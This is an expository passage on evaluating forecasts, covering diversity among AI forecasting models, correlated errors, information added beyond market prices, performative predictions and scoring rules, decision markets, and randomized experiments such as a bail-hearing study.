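A language model usually gives somewhat different answers when asked the same question again, so a second forecast from it isn't an exact copy of the first. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI system that searches the news before forecasting, averaging ten forecasts from the same system lowered the Brier loss from 0.1182 to 0.1140. By the identity, the difference of 0.0042 is the spread, so the ten forecasts typically lay about 6 percentage points from their average. Most of the gain came from averaging the first five forecasts.

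The logarithmic loss has a similar identity, but for a different way of combining forecasts. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that each loss in a broad family has its own matching combination rule. For probabilities under the logarithmic loss, the rule averages the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Forecasts of 90% and 50% have odds of 9 and 1, so the combined odds are 3 and the combined forecast is 75%. The logarithmic loss of this forecast is 0.11 below the members' average loss whether or not it freezes. The ordinary average, 70%, also has a lower loss than the members' average, but the difference is 0.04 if it freezes and 0.29 if it doesn't, so the gain depends on the outcome as well as on the members' disagreement.

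### Which models a team can spare

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) computed how removing AI models from a team changes its score. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament for AI systems. The five models were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, an open model given extra training on forecasting questions. Each team consisted of five forecasts, with at most three from any one model, which allows 101 different teams. The researchers averaged each team's probabilities and scored the average with Metaculus's baseline score, a rescaled logarithmic score on which a 50% forecast earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100.

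The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. For each model in it, Aitchison and colleagues subtracted the score of the best team that excluded that model from the score of the best team overall. They call the result replaceability, although a high value means that a model is hard to replace. Grok 4 had the highest value, about 1.7 points, though it ranked third when scored alone. The specially trained model had about 0.6, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each had less than 0.1.

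GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave similar forecasts, so either could replace the other. Mixing the two in any proportion gained at most 0.6 points over the better one alone, while adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7. Their low values don't mean that the team could drop both without its forecasts getting worse, just as the department could not cancel both of its chart-reading models.

Aitchison and colleagues treat the ranking of the members as robust and the exact values as indicative, but they report no confidence intervals for either. With 113 questions, a 95% interval around 1.7 points excludes zero only if the difference between the two teams' scores has a standard deviation below about 9 points per question. The standard deviation may be larger than that. For example, if one of five forecasts drops by 20 percentage points, a team forecast of 74% becomes 70%, and the team's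 score falls by 8 points if the event happens and rises by 21 if it doesn't.

They also used the same questions to pick the best team and to measure its lead, which favours whichever models were lucky on those questions. They work for Mantic, which builds AI forecasting systems, and the specially trained model is one of the two that do well. The result fits the ambiguity decomposition, but somebody should repeat it on new questions before replacing GPT-5 with Grok 4.

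### How many forecasters a group is worth

The value of another member depends on how closely its errors follow the errors of the others. Suppose each of $k$ forecasters has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of every pair have correlation $r$. The error of their average then has variance

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}.$$

With independent errors, $n$ forecasters would bring the variance down to $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective size of the group:

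$$n=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling in 1965.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro puts the effective size of the trio at about 1.3, but the formula gives $3/(1+2\times0.77)$, or 1.2. The formula's upper limit for any number of such models is $1/r$, or 1.3. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging their forecasts can't remove a bias they share.

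The correlation overstates how much the models' judgement has in common. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, so every forecaster's error includes the same unpredictable part of the outcome. Suppose every event is a fair coin toss and each forecaster says 50% plus some independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance of each error is $0.25+0.01$, and the 0.25 is shared because it comes from the coin toss. The errors therefore have a correlation of 0.96, even though the forecasters' own mistakes are unrelated.

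Spiro's other results allow a rough correction. The Metaculus community had a Brier loss of 0.084 on these questions, so the unpredictable part can't be much larger than that. The models' losses were 0.16 to 0.18. Subtracting 0.084 from both the shared and the total variance still leaves a correlation of about 0.5, which gives three models an effective size of 1.5. This assumes the models didn't already know the outcomes. Some probably did, since they answered in 2025 about events as early as 2019, but leaving out the 27% of questions that looked leaked barely changed Spiro's correlation.

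A newer test also found strongly correlated errors. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave four Claude models and two Qwen models questions from Polymarket, without search results. On questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards, the average correlation between two models' squared errors was 0.62, and 0.75 when both were Claude models. The unpredictable part of each outcome affects every model's squared error, so these figures also overstate how much judgement the models share. Li and colleagues suggest that the models all hedge towards the base rate when they don't know an answer.

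Statistical models have the same problem. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined the ensemble that the US Centers for Disease Control used to forecast COVID-19 cases. The ensemble's average absolute error was about 34% below that of a baseline. If the member models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated, simple averaging would have cut the error by about 97%.

Human forecasters can add some of the missing variety. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger and Tuminauskaite (2024) gave two language models the median human forecast, which made the models' own forecasts 17–28% more accurate. But averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate than giving the models the human one. Moving towards the human forecast improved the models' own scores, but a combined forecast works best when each member contributes something the other lacks.

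People and models still make many of the same errors. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found positive correlations between human and model errors on several benchmarks. Telling a model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

They also explain why this matters to someone who doesn't know how good the model is. If she knew exactly how the model's forecasts, her own forecasts and the truth varied together, she could choose a weight that let her benefit from any new information in the model's forecasts. If she knows only that the model is at least slightly informative, some weight is still sure to help her when her errors and the model's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. When the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only up to a limit. In their analysis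 with normally distributed errors, if noise makes up 40% of the variance of her own forecasts, the covariance between her errors and the model's must be below 0.4 times the lowest covariance she is willing to assume between the model's forecasts and the truth. She can tolerate more correlation when her own forecasts are worse and the model's are better.

### Subtracting the market's loss

On many questions, the group a forecaster might join is a prediction market, whose price already combines what many traders know. Because anyone can copy a price, some benchmarks subtract the forecaster's loss from the price's loss and report the difference, often called the edge. *Foresight Arena* (2026) uses such a measure and predicts an edge of only about 0.01 to 0.03 on Polymarket. At the standard deviation of 0.15 used earlier, detecting a true edge of that size with 80% power takes about 200 to 1,760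 independent questions.

When everyone answers the same questions, the edge can't change a ranking. Let $L_f$ be forecaster $f$'s average loss and $L_0$ the price's average loss on the same questions. Then

$$\text{edge}_f=L_0-L_f,$$

and $L_0$ is the same number for every forecaster. If $L_f<L_g$, then $\text{edge}_f>\text{edge}_g$, so the forecaster with the lowest loss always has the highest edge. The proof works for any scoring rule and any reference forecast.

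The two rankings can differ if forecasters choose their questions. Suppose one forecaster has a loss of 0.18 on questions where the price loses 0.20, and another has a loss of 0.04 on questions where the price loses 0.05. The second has the lower loss, but the first has the larger edge, 0.02 against 0.01. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) shows that the usual statistical adjustment for difficulty, which estimates a separate effect for each question, also removes the price's loss. After that adjustment, the edge again ranks forecasters exactly as the Brier loss does.

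ForecastBench's leaderboard for July 2024 illustrates the problem. The market price had a Brier loss of 0.069, lower than that of any of the 130 entries built from language models, so every entry had a negative edge. The best entry, GPT-4o with the market price in its prompt, had a loss of 0.100, and 14 of the top 15 entries had received the price. Ranking by edge would have put the entries that copied the price most successfully first, as ranking by Brier loss did.

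*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which introduces the benchmark Prophet Arena, measures the average return from betting one unit on each market according to a model's forecast. This measure can rank models differently, because payoffs depend on the price at which the model bets. It also discards information, because at a price of 50%, forecasts of 55% and 95% lead to the same bet.

### Information beyond the price

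A forecaster can have a higher loss than the price and still know something that the price doesn't reflect. To look for such knowledge, a statistician predicts the outcomes from the price alone and then from the price and the forecast together. With $x$ for the price and $p$ for the forecast, the second model gives the event a probability $q$ such that

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=a+b\ln\frac{x}{1-x}+c\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

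and the first leaves out the last term. The statistician chooses $a$, $b$ and $c$ to fit the outcomes as well as possible. The incremental log-likelihood is the amount by which the average logarithmic loss falls when the forecast enters the model. Its unit is the nat, and an increment of 0.09 nats means that the probability given to the actual outcome typically rises by about 9%.

Suppose the price is 50% every night, and a forecaster correctly says 80% on half the nights and 20% on the others. Her increment is $\ln 2-0.50=0.19$ nats. A second forecaster swaps the two, saying 20% when she says 80% and 80% when she says 20%. His Brier loss is 0.52, much worse than the price's 0.25, but his increment is also 0.19 because the fitted $c$ is negative, which reverses his forecasts. The increment measures the information a statistician could extract from the forecasts, so it is of little use to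 a department that takes them at face value.

The increment is also too high in small samples. Adding a variable never makes the best fit worse, so even random numbers seem to contain some information. If a forecast adds nothing, $2N$ times the measured increment over $N$ questions approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has mean 1. The expected increment is therefore

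$$\frac{1}{2N},$$

or 0.002 nats for 250 questions and 0.018 for 28. Subtracting this amount removes most of the bias.

In an unreviewed preprint, Vaticinus Research, a group that builds forecasting systems, applied the corrected measure to 370,972 resolved forecasts by language models from 25 rounds of ForecastBench between July 2024 and May 2026. On average, the models added about 0.001 nats to the price. The uncorrected figure was 0.005, about three quarters of which was bias. Newer models did no better than older ones, and the estimated trend was slightly downward.

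The preprint also reanalyses ForecastBench's comparison of models with and without the market price. When given the price, all 17 model families moved closer to it and lowered their Brier loss, typically by 0.033. But the increment stayed close to zero, at 0.001 nats without the price and 0.003 with it. The models scored better because they copied the price, and a user who already had the price gained almost nothing from them.

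Superforecasters did much better than the models. In the one round for which ForecastBench has released human forecasts, 23 superforecasters added an average of 0.091 nats after the correction, although each answered only about 28 market questions. On the 56 questions that at least one of them answered, they added 0.087 nats more than the models did. The 95% interval for this difference runs from 0.004 to 0.177, so the preprint's headline ratio of 75 to 1 is very uncertain.

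Part of the superforecasters' lead may also come from timing. The price in this comparison had a Brier loss of 0.131 on their questions, while the price on the day the forecasts were due had a loss of about 0.10 on almost the same questions. From these numbers, the preprint appears to have used the older price that ForecastBench displays. If it did, some of what the superforecasters added was ten days of news that the market price soon reflected too.

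### Systems that add to the price

Other studies have found AI systems that do improve a combined forecast. *AIA Forecaster* tested its system on 1,610 questions from actively traded markets. The system's Brier loss was 0.126 and the market price's was 0.111, but a weighted average of the two forecasts had a loss of 0.106. The best weights were 0.33 for the system (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47) and 0.67 for the price. By the weighted form of the ambiguity decomposition, a gain of this size means the system typically differed from the price by about 20 percentage points, so it was not just copying the price.

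This was a backtest, and the system could search the web. The report estimates that 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date. Such leaks are especially harmful here because they give the system information that the price lacks. Removing suspicious results hardly changed the system's loss on ForecastBench, but the report did not repeat that check for the combination with the price. The 1,610 questions came from only 322 markets, with five dates for each. In a live test, where leaks were impossible, the system's loss was 0.100 and the price's was 0.111, but only 64 markets had closed and the difference could be due to chance.

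*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) reports a similar gain on "mention markets", where people bet on whether someone will say a certain word, for example in a company's earnings call. Combining the market price with a language model's forecast gave better predictions than the price alone. The model had relevant texts to read, which traders may not study carefully.

These results are compatible with the ForecastBench analysis, which covers mostly models without live research and prices on general questions. The systems with search tools that outside teams entered in ForecastBench had an average increment of 0.004 nats, compared with 0.001 for the standard models, but their average fell to about zero when Vaticinus Research left out the best round. A language model by itself seems to add little to a good price. Research might add more, but the evidence for that is still thin.

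How much a source of information improves a forecast also depends on what the user already has. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) considers two ways of forecasting company earnings, one of which can extract more from public financial records. If adding the market price reduces the weaker method's loss from 0.20 to 0.15 and the stronger method's from 0.16 to 0.14, the improvement is 0.05 for the weaker method and 0.02 for the stronger one.

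### The trader who moved the price

Even a perfectly measured increment can differ from a forecaster's causal contribution. Suppose a market on frost opens at 50% every evening. One trader reads the pressure chart and correctly puts the chance of frost at 80% on half the nights and 20% on the others. She trades until the price matches her forecast. The closing price has an average Brier loss of 0.16, and her forecast adds nothing to it because the two are identical. Without her, the price would have stayed at 50%, with a loss of 0.25, so her causal contribution is a reduction of 0.09. An evaluator who compared her forecast with the closing price would wrongly conclude that the market would be just as accurate without her.

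It is just as easy to mistake a positive increment for a contribution to the market. A colleague with a satellite picture may have information that the closing price doesn't reflect, which gives him a positive increment, but he contributes nothing to the market if he only writes his forecasts in a diary.

Comparing the trader with the opening price, or looking at who moved it, gives her credit in this case but can also credit a trader who made no difference. If a second trader with the same chart would have made the same trades a minute later, the closing price doesn't depend on the first trader. Profits have the same problem. In the markets studied in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), the traders' total profit depends only on the first price, the last price and the outcome, and the trader who arrives first can take all of it even if the market would have reached the same price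 without her.

Someone who moves a price may also have taken the information from another market. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that election prices on Kalshi closely followed those on Polymarket, the betting exchange Betfair and bookmakers' sites. The paper notes that data from one exchange can't show whether information first entered the price there or traders brought in prices from elsewhere.

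A forecast that moves first also doesn't necessarily influence those that follow. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) examined market prices around the release of new public forecasts. Revisions to one of these, the US National Blend of Models, moved towards the existing market price about four times as much as the price moved towards the forecast. The price therefore contained information that the public forecast included only later. But the weather service need not have looked at the market, since the two could have responded to the same weather data at different speeds.

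If information is costly, some traders must be able to profit from it before the price reflects it. *ForesightFlow* (2026) cites Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz's 1980 argument that perfectly informative prices can't coexist with costly information, because nobody would pay to learn what the price already revealed. Such profits seem to go to few people. According to earlier studies cited in *Whether Is Not When* (2026), the top 1% of profitable Polymarket users took 76.5% of the profits, and a small minority of skilled accounts made its prices accurate. If those accounts were scored against the closing price, many might show no improvement over it.

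The same could be true of the language models on ForecastBench. If traders consult such models before they bet, the price already reflects much of the information in their forecasts. Adding those forecasts to the price would then improve accuracy by almost nothing, even if the price would be less accurate had traders not consulted the models.

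## Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast that a bank may fail can make the failure more likely, because depositors who read it may all withdraw their money. Traders who act on a forecast change a market price, but usually not the event they are betting on. The proof that the Brier loss is proper doesn't cover forecasts like the one about the bank, because it assumes that the probability of the event stays the same whatever the forecaster reports. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the person paying her can influence the event. They call forecasts that influence the event performative.

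### Correct forecasts as fixed points

Let $f(p)$ be the probability of the event if the forecaster publishes $p$, or $P(\text{event} \mid do(\text{publish } p))$ in the notation for interventions. A forecast is correct if it equals the probability it brings about:

$$f(p)=p.$$

Such a $p$ is a fixed point of $f$. If the forecast has no influence on the outcome, $f$ is constant and its value is the only fixed point, so the definition agrees with the ordinary one.

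A self-fulfilling forecast causes itself to be correct. In an example from Chan (2022), *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, people who read that prices will rise quickly buy goods early, which pushes prices up. A self-defeating forecast causes itself to be wrong. If a forecaster says that a candidate is almost certain to win, some of the candidate's supporters may stay at home. In Chan's model, a candidate who would otherwise have an 80% chance of winning has only a 69% chance once someone publishes the 80% forecast. The correct forecast is about 73%, because publishing that figure lowers the chance to about 73%.

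For a yes-or-no event, a correct forecast always exists if $f$ is continuous. The graph of $f$ starts on or above the diagonal at $p=0$ and ends on or below it at $p=1$, so it must meet the diagonal. There may be more than one correct forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's forecast of a bank run for which 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier loss, 0.09, although depositors would much prefer the first.

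If people's response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Boeken and colleagues give an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Suppose a large outbreak is certain without social distancing and impossible with it, and policymakers impose distancing only when the forecast probability of an outbreak is above 50%. Any forecast above 50% then prevents the outbreak, and any other forecast lets it happen. The forecaster's lowest possible Brier loss is 0.25, which she gets by forecasting exactly 50%, in which case the outbreak happens.

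### A bank that may fail

Suppose a bank fails with probability 80% if depositors run on it and 20% if they don't, and that the probability of a run equals the published probability $p$ of failure. Then

$$f(p)=0.8p+0.2(1-p)=0.2+0.6p.$$

The only correct forecast is 0.5. The forecaster's expected Brier loss is

$$f(p)(1-p)^2+(1-f(p))\,p^2 \;=\; 0.2+0.2\,p(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p=0.5$:

| Published forecast | True probability of failure | Expected Brier loss |
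|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 32% | 0.232 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The accurate forecast gets the worst score of any available report. Better verification can't fix this because everyone can already see whether the bank failed, and scoring more such banks would only confirm the losses in the table.

As before, the expected loss is the squared error, $(p-f)^2$, plus the uncertainty of the event, $f(1-f)$. A forecaster without influence can reduce only the first term. In this example, announcing certain failure adds 0.04 to the first term but cuts the second from 0.25 to 0.16. The logarithmic loss has a milder form of the same problem. It deters claims of certainty, but the reports that minimize expected loss are about 17% and 83%, at 0.665 compared with 0.693 for the correct forecast.

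The bank is a special case of a model that both Chan and Oesterheld and colleagues study,

$$f(p)=p^*+a(p-p^*),$$

where $p^*$ is the correct forecast and $a$ is the strength of the influence. If $a$ is below one half and the best report under the Brier loss lies between 0 and 1, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

$$p-f(p)=a\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

With $p^*=0.8$ and $a=0.1$, the forecaster does best by reporting about 84%, which makes the true probability about 80%. If $a$ is above one half, as it is for the bank, an extreme report is always best.

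Influence can also push reports away from the extremes. In the election example, the best report is about 68%, below the correct 73%. Understating the favourite's chances keeps the favourite's supporters voting and raises his true chance to 76%, which makes the result easier to predict.

Such distortions are typical. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for a random $f$ from a suitably smooth distribution, a best report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never correct. In their simulations of 948 random influences on events with five possible outcomes, the Euclidean distance between the best-scoring forecast and the distribution it brought about averaged 0.10.

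### Better rules, audits and learning

For yes-or-no events, an evaluator who knows an upper limit on a forecast's influence can choose a proper rule that makes the error as small as she likes. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with rules based on an exponential curve. In the bank example, the convex function $G(p)=e^{60p}$ gives a best report of 52.5% and a true probability of 51.5%, an error of one percentage point. But a small misreport then lowers the expected score about 22,000 times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half, and no company could sensibly pay a forecaster on that scale. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a small error has stakes that vary enormously, and that with three possible outcomes no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

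Chan instead considers audits with an expected penalty proportional to the squared distance between the report and $p^*$. For the bank, a penalty above 0.2 times the squared distance is enough to make 50% the best report. When $p^*$ is any other probability strictly between 0 and 1, no finite penalty makes $p^*$ the best report if a strictly proper rule also determines the forecaster's pay. Paying her a fixed salary and relying on the audit alone works only if the auditor can tell how far her report was from the right probability, and an auditor who could do that reliably would have little need for the forecaster.

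A forecaster who ignores her own influence may reach the correct forecast by trial and error. Suppose she publishes the same probability of failure for many similar banks, then publishes the share that failed as her next forecast. If she starts at 90%, her next forecasts are 74%, 64% and 59%, approaching 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues, whose main interest is AI systems that only make predictions, show that some training methods lead to correct forecasts in this way. They also show that a prediction market's price in equilibrium is close to a correct forecast if each trader has little weight in the market.

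### Forecasts conditional on the response

Boeken and colleagues ask for conditional forecasts, so that a correct forecast exists again. In the epidemic example, the forecaster says that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Both statements are correct whatever the policymakers do. In the bank example, she says the bank has an 80% chance of failing if there is a run and a 20% chance if there isn't. Climate scientists similarly forecast warming separately for different levels of emissions.

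This works if the conditioning variable separates the forecast from the outcome, meaning that once we know the variable's value, the forecast makes no further difference to the probability of the outcome. Conditioning on a run would not be enough if the forecast also led other banks to stop lending to this one. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables can affect which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if there is such a separation.

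A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee honest forecasts when a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose a bank has a 95% chance of failing if depositors run and a 20% chance if they don't, and a forecaster reports both chances. If she reports them honestly, her expected Brier loss is 0.0475 with a run and 0.16 without one, so she would prefer a run. If depositors run whenever her no-run forecast is above 50%, she can cause a run by reporting 60% instead of 20%. Because the run happens, nobody tests the false forecast, and her score depends only on her honest forecast of 95%.

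In other cases, the forecaster may gain by misreporting the probability for the condition that actually occurs. Boeken and colleagues show that, with no restriction on how people respond to forecasts, classical scoring rules generally fail to elicit correct forecasts even for that condition. They offer two remedies.

One scoring method applies when a decision maker always chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to the forecast, and the forecast affects the outcome only through that action. The forecaster receives the decision maker's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus a small bonus from a strictly proper rule for her forecast about the chosen action. To set the bonus, the evaluator must know a minimum gap between the expected utilities of any two actions. If the gap is always more than 0.1, a bonus of at most 0.1 can't make a worse action more attractive to the forecaster.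 She then has a strict incentive to report correctly about the chosen action, but not about the others.

The other remedy is to penalise only the forecaster's error and leave out the uncertainty of the event. The evaluator needs an unbiased estimate of that error, which for the Brier loss takes at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast and the same conditions. Suppose a published probability $p$ applies to two similar banks that fail independently. The forecaster's loss is $(1-p)^2$ if both fail, $p^2$ if neither does, and $-p(1-p)$ if exactly one does. Her expected loss is then

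$$(p-f(p))^2,$$

which is 0 for the correct forecast of 50% and 0.04 for a claim of certainty. This method doesn't require separation, but a correct forecast must exist for the conditions that can occur. It doesn't work for a single bank, because one outcome is not enough to estimate how uncertain the event was.

### Forecasts used to choose an action

People often ask for forecasts to choose between actions, and they observe only the outcome of the action they choose. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that a forecaster can therefore profit from a false forecast about a rejected action. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever is more likely to make a profit. The company runs a decision market, which has a separate prediction market for each action and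 cancels the bets on the action the company doesn't take.

The current forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a 40% chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. She earns the amount by which she improves the previous forecast's quadratic score, a rescaled Brier score on which higher is better. If she is honest, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing, because she didn't change the wind forecast. If she corrects the solar forecast but claims wind has no chance of profit, the company invests in solar, with a one-third chance of profit instead of 40%, and she expects to earn 2/9.

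Chen and colleagues show that the expert has a strict incentive to report all her beliefs honestly only if the company takes every action with some positive probability. For example, the company could take the action that looks best with probability 90% and the other with probability 10%, then divide the expert's score by the probability of the action it took. This gives more weight to the score when the company takes the less likely action, so both forecasts count equally on average. An honest expert expects to score 2/9, or about 0.22, for correcting the solar forecast. If she corrects the solar forecast but lies about wind, she expects to lose 0.32 on the wind forecast, for a total of about −0.10.

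The drawback is that the company must sometimes take an action it believes is worse. In this example, that lowers its chance of profit only from 40% to 39.3%, but sometimes giving patients the treatment believed to be worse may be unacceptable. Taking the worse action less often reduces this loss but makes the payments more erratic. If the company took it 1% of the time, it would have to multiply the score by 100 each time.

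In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a company that always follows an expert's recommendation. If the company paid her according to the Brier loss, she might recommend an investment that was certain to lose money, because she could predict its outcome perfectly. They prove that a payment rule that never rewards a bad recommendation can give her a strict incentive to reveal only which action is best and its expected utility, so it can't also reward her for reporting how risky the action is.

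The rules that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose the company offers her 100 shares, one at each whole-cent price from 1 cent to $1, and each share pays $1 if the investment makes a profit. If she recommends wind, which she thinks has a 40% chance, she buys the shares that cost up to 40 cents and expects to gain $7.80. If she recommends solar, she buys 33 shares and expects to gain $5.39. She therefore recommends wind, and the company can tell from the number of shares she buys how likely she thinks it is to succeed.

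McCarthy's weatherman had to take over the whole business because he bore the full cost of his experiments. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, the expert already has her information, so even a small share gives her a reason to recommend the best action. McCarthy also noted that selling the business may fail if the contractor can't afford it, and that the problem gets harder when the result depends on several people.

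An expert's earnings from shares are a poor measure of her forecasting ability. An expert who advises a company with excellent projects will earn more than an equally good forecaster whose client has only bad ones.

### Influence mistaken for knowledge

Suppose a newspaper columnist who knows nothing about banks tosses a coin before writing about each one. On heads she announces that the bank will certainly fail, and on tails that it will certainly survive. If her readers respond as in the bank example, 80% of her announcements come true and her average Brier loss is 0.20. An analyst who correctly gives similar banks a 50% chance of failing has a loss of 0.25.

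The columnist's refinement score is 0.16, much better than the 0.25 she would get by stating the base rate. Refinement usually indicates expertise, but here her forecasts separate the banks that fail from those that survive only because her readers believed her. Her calibration score of 0.04 shows that she is overconfident, as are many people who do know their subject.

Her score is also a poor guide to her effect on the banks. If she always announced failure, 80% of them would fail, and if she always announced survival, 20% would, but her loss would be 0.20 either way. If readers would otherwise have seen the analyst's 50%, she lowers the expected loss of the published forecasts by 0.05, so by the earlier definition she makes a positive causal contribution to their accuracy. This is true even if she always announces failure, which raises the share of banks that fail from 50% to 80%.

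Someone other than the forecaster may also control the outcome. *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention* describes an extreme case in which a forecaster expects policymakers to hold an outcome at exactly 2%. He has no reason to study the economy, because he can forecast 2% and be right. His perfect record depends on the policymakers keeping the outcome at 2%.

### Checking for influence

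For many questions, the forecast has a negligible effect on the outcome. The road forecaster can't change the temperature at the airport, so $f$ is constant and the ordinary theory applies. It would not apply if the department asked her to forecast accidents. Suppose she correctly expects a 30% chance of an accident on untreated roads, and the department salts them in response, which cuts the chance to 5%. Her forecast would look much too high because the department had acted on it.

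An evaluator should ask who sees a forecast before the question resolves and whether they could affect the outcome. She can rule out most influence by keeping forecasts sealed until then, although a forecaster may still affect an event in other ways, such as by advising the people involved. If the forecasts must be public, short horizons give people less time to respond. Boeken and colleagues cite a study of Covid-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland that used short horizons for this reason.

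The evaluator can check this more directly by choosing at random which forecasts to publish and which to withhold. If depositors otherwise assume a 50% chance of failure, 80% of banks will fail when the columnist's forecast of failure is published, but only 50% will fail when it stays sealed. With about 36 banks in each group, the evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If publication raised the failure rate only from 50% to 55%, the same chance of detection would require about 1,560 banks in each group.

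A weak influence is therefore hard to detect, but it does less damage. A rise from 50% to 55% after an announcement of certain failure corresponds to $a=0.1$ in the linear model. If a forecaster has that much influence and the correct forecast is 80%, misreporting can lower her expected Brier loss by only about 0.001. With $a=0.01$, the reduction is less than 0.00001.

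## Experiments and credit rules that measure contribution

An evaluator can learn how publishing a forecast affects the event it predicts by choosing at random which forecasts to publish and which to seal. Similarly, she can measure a component's contribution to a joint system by deciding at random when the rest of the system may use it. She needs an experiment if the other components react to it, because deleting its forecasts from the logs doesn't undo those reactions.

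### Withholding a component at random

Suppose the road department draws lots each evening to decide whether its forecaster sees the model's forecast. It then estimates the model's contribution as

$$\hat C=\bar L_{\text{withheld}}-\bar L_{\text{shown}},$$

the average loss on evenings without the model's forecast minus the average loss on evenings with it. Over many evenings, the estimate approaches 0.09 if she copies the model and would otherwise say 50%, and 0 if she reads the pressure chart herself. About 56 evenings of each kind give an 80% chance of detecting a contribution of 0.09.

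Small contributions take much longer to detect. When the department compared two forecasters on the same questions, it needed about 1,760 questions to detect an advantage of 0.01. Here each evening has only one condition, so chance variation in the weather doesn't cancel out. With a standard deviation of 0.24 in each condition, detecting a contribution of 0.01 takes about 9,000 evenings per condition. The department can reduce that number by adjusting for the losses of a forecast that the lots can't affect, such as the one on television. If the television forecast's losses have a correlation of 0.9 with the department's, about 1,700 evenings per condition are enough.

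The estimate assumes that showing the model's forecast on one evening has no effect on other evenings. This fails if the forecaster learns from the model. Suppose she learns enough to forecast 70% or 30% on her own when the correct figures are 80% and 20%. Her loss is then 0.17 on the withheld evenings and 0.16 on the others. The estimate is therefore 0.01, even though she would still be forecasting 50% if the department had never had the model. Withholding the forecast for whole months, or from some people throughout, reduces this problem but leaves fewer independent comparisons.

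How people adapt to the model's absence also matters. An evening without the model shows how the forecaster copes at short notice. If the department cancelled the model for good, she might learn to read the chart, or the department might hire someone who can. The experiment would then overstate the long-run loss from cancelling. Finally, the department has to specify what replaces the model on withheld evenings, such as a blank screen, the base rate or a cheaper model.

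### Advice to judges

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, ran an experiment on bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person must post cash bail or can go free on a promise to return. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date or a new crime, and other rules turn the scores into a recommendation. For each case, the experimenters randomly chose whether to show the judge the scores and recommendation or withhold them.

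Judging these decisions is harder than scoring a frost forecast, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as a mistake if the person would have behaved well without it, but when a judge requires bail, nobody sees what would have happened without it. The error rates with and without the recommendation are therefore both unknown, but randomly assigning the recommendation still identifies the difference between them.

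Suppose there are 100 people in each group. Without the recommendation, judges release 75 people without bail, of whom 15 miss court and 60 appear. With it they release 70, of whom 12 miss court and 58 appear. There are three fewer mistaken releases. Since the lots make the groups alike on average, each contains about the same number of people who would appear if released. Two fewer of them went free in the group with the recommendation, so two more must have had to post bail unnecessarily. The recommendation therefore prevents three mistakes and causes two, a net improvement of one per 100 cases. In general, the change in the error rate is

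$$\Delta P(\text{released, misses court})-\Delta P(\text{released, appears}),$$

where $\Delta$ is the proportion with the recommendation minus the proportion without it. Both terms use only people whom the judges released without bail.

The 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analyses 1,891 cases. Judges agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they couldn't see it and in 75.5% when they could. Seeing it therefore influenced their decisions, but it didn't significantly change their error rate. These are interim data, which the preprint presents as an illustration of the method rather than as the trial's final result.

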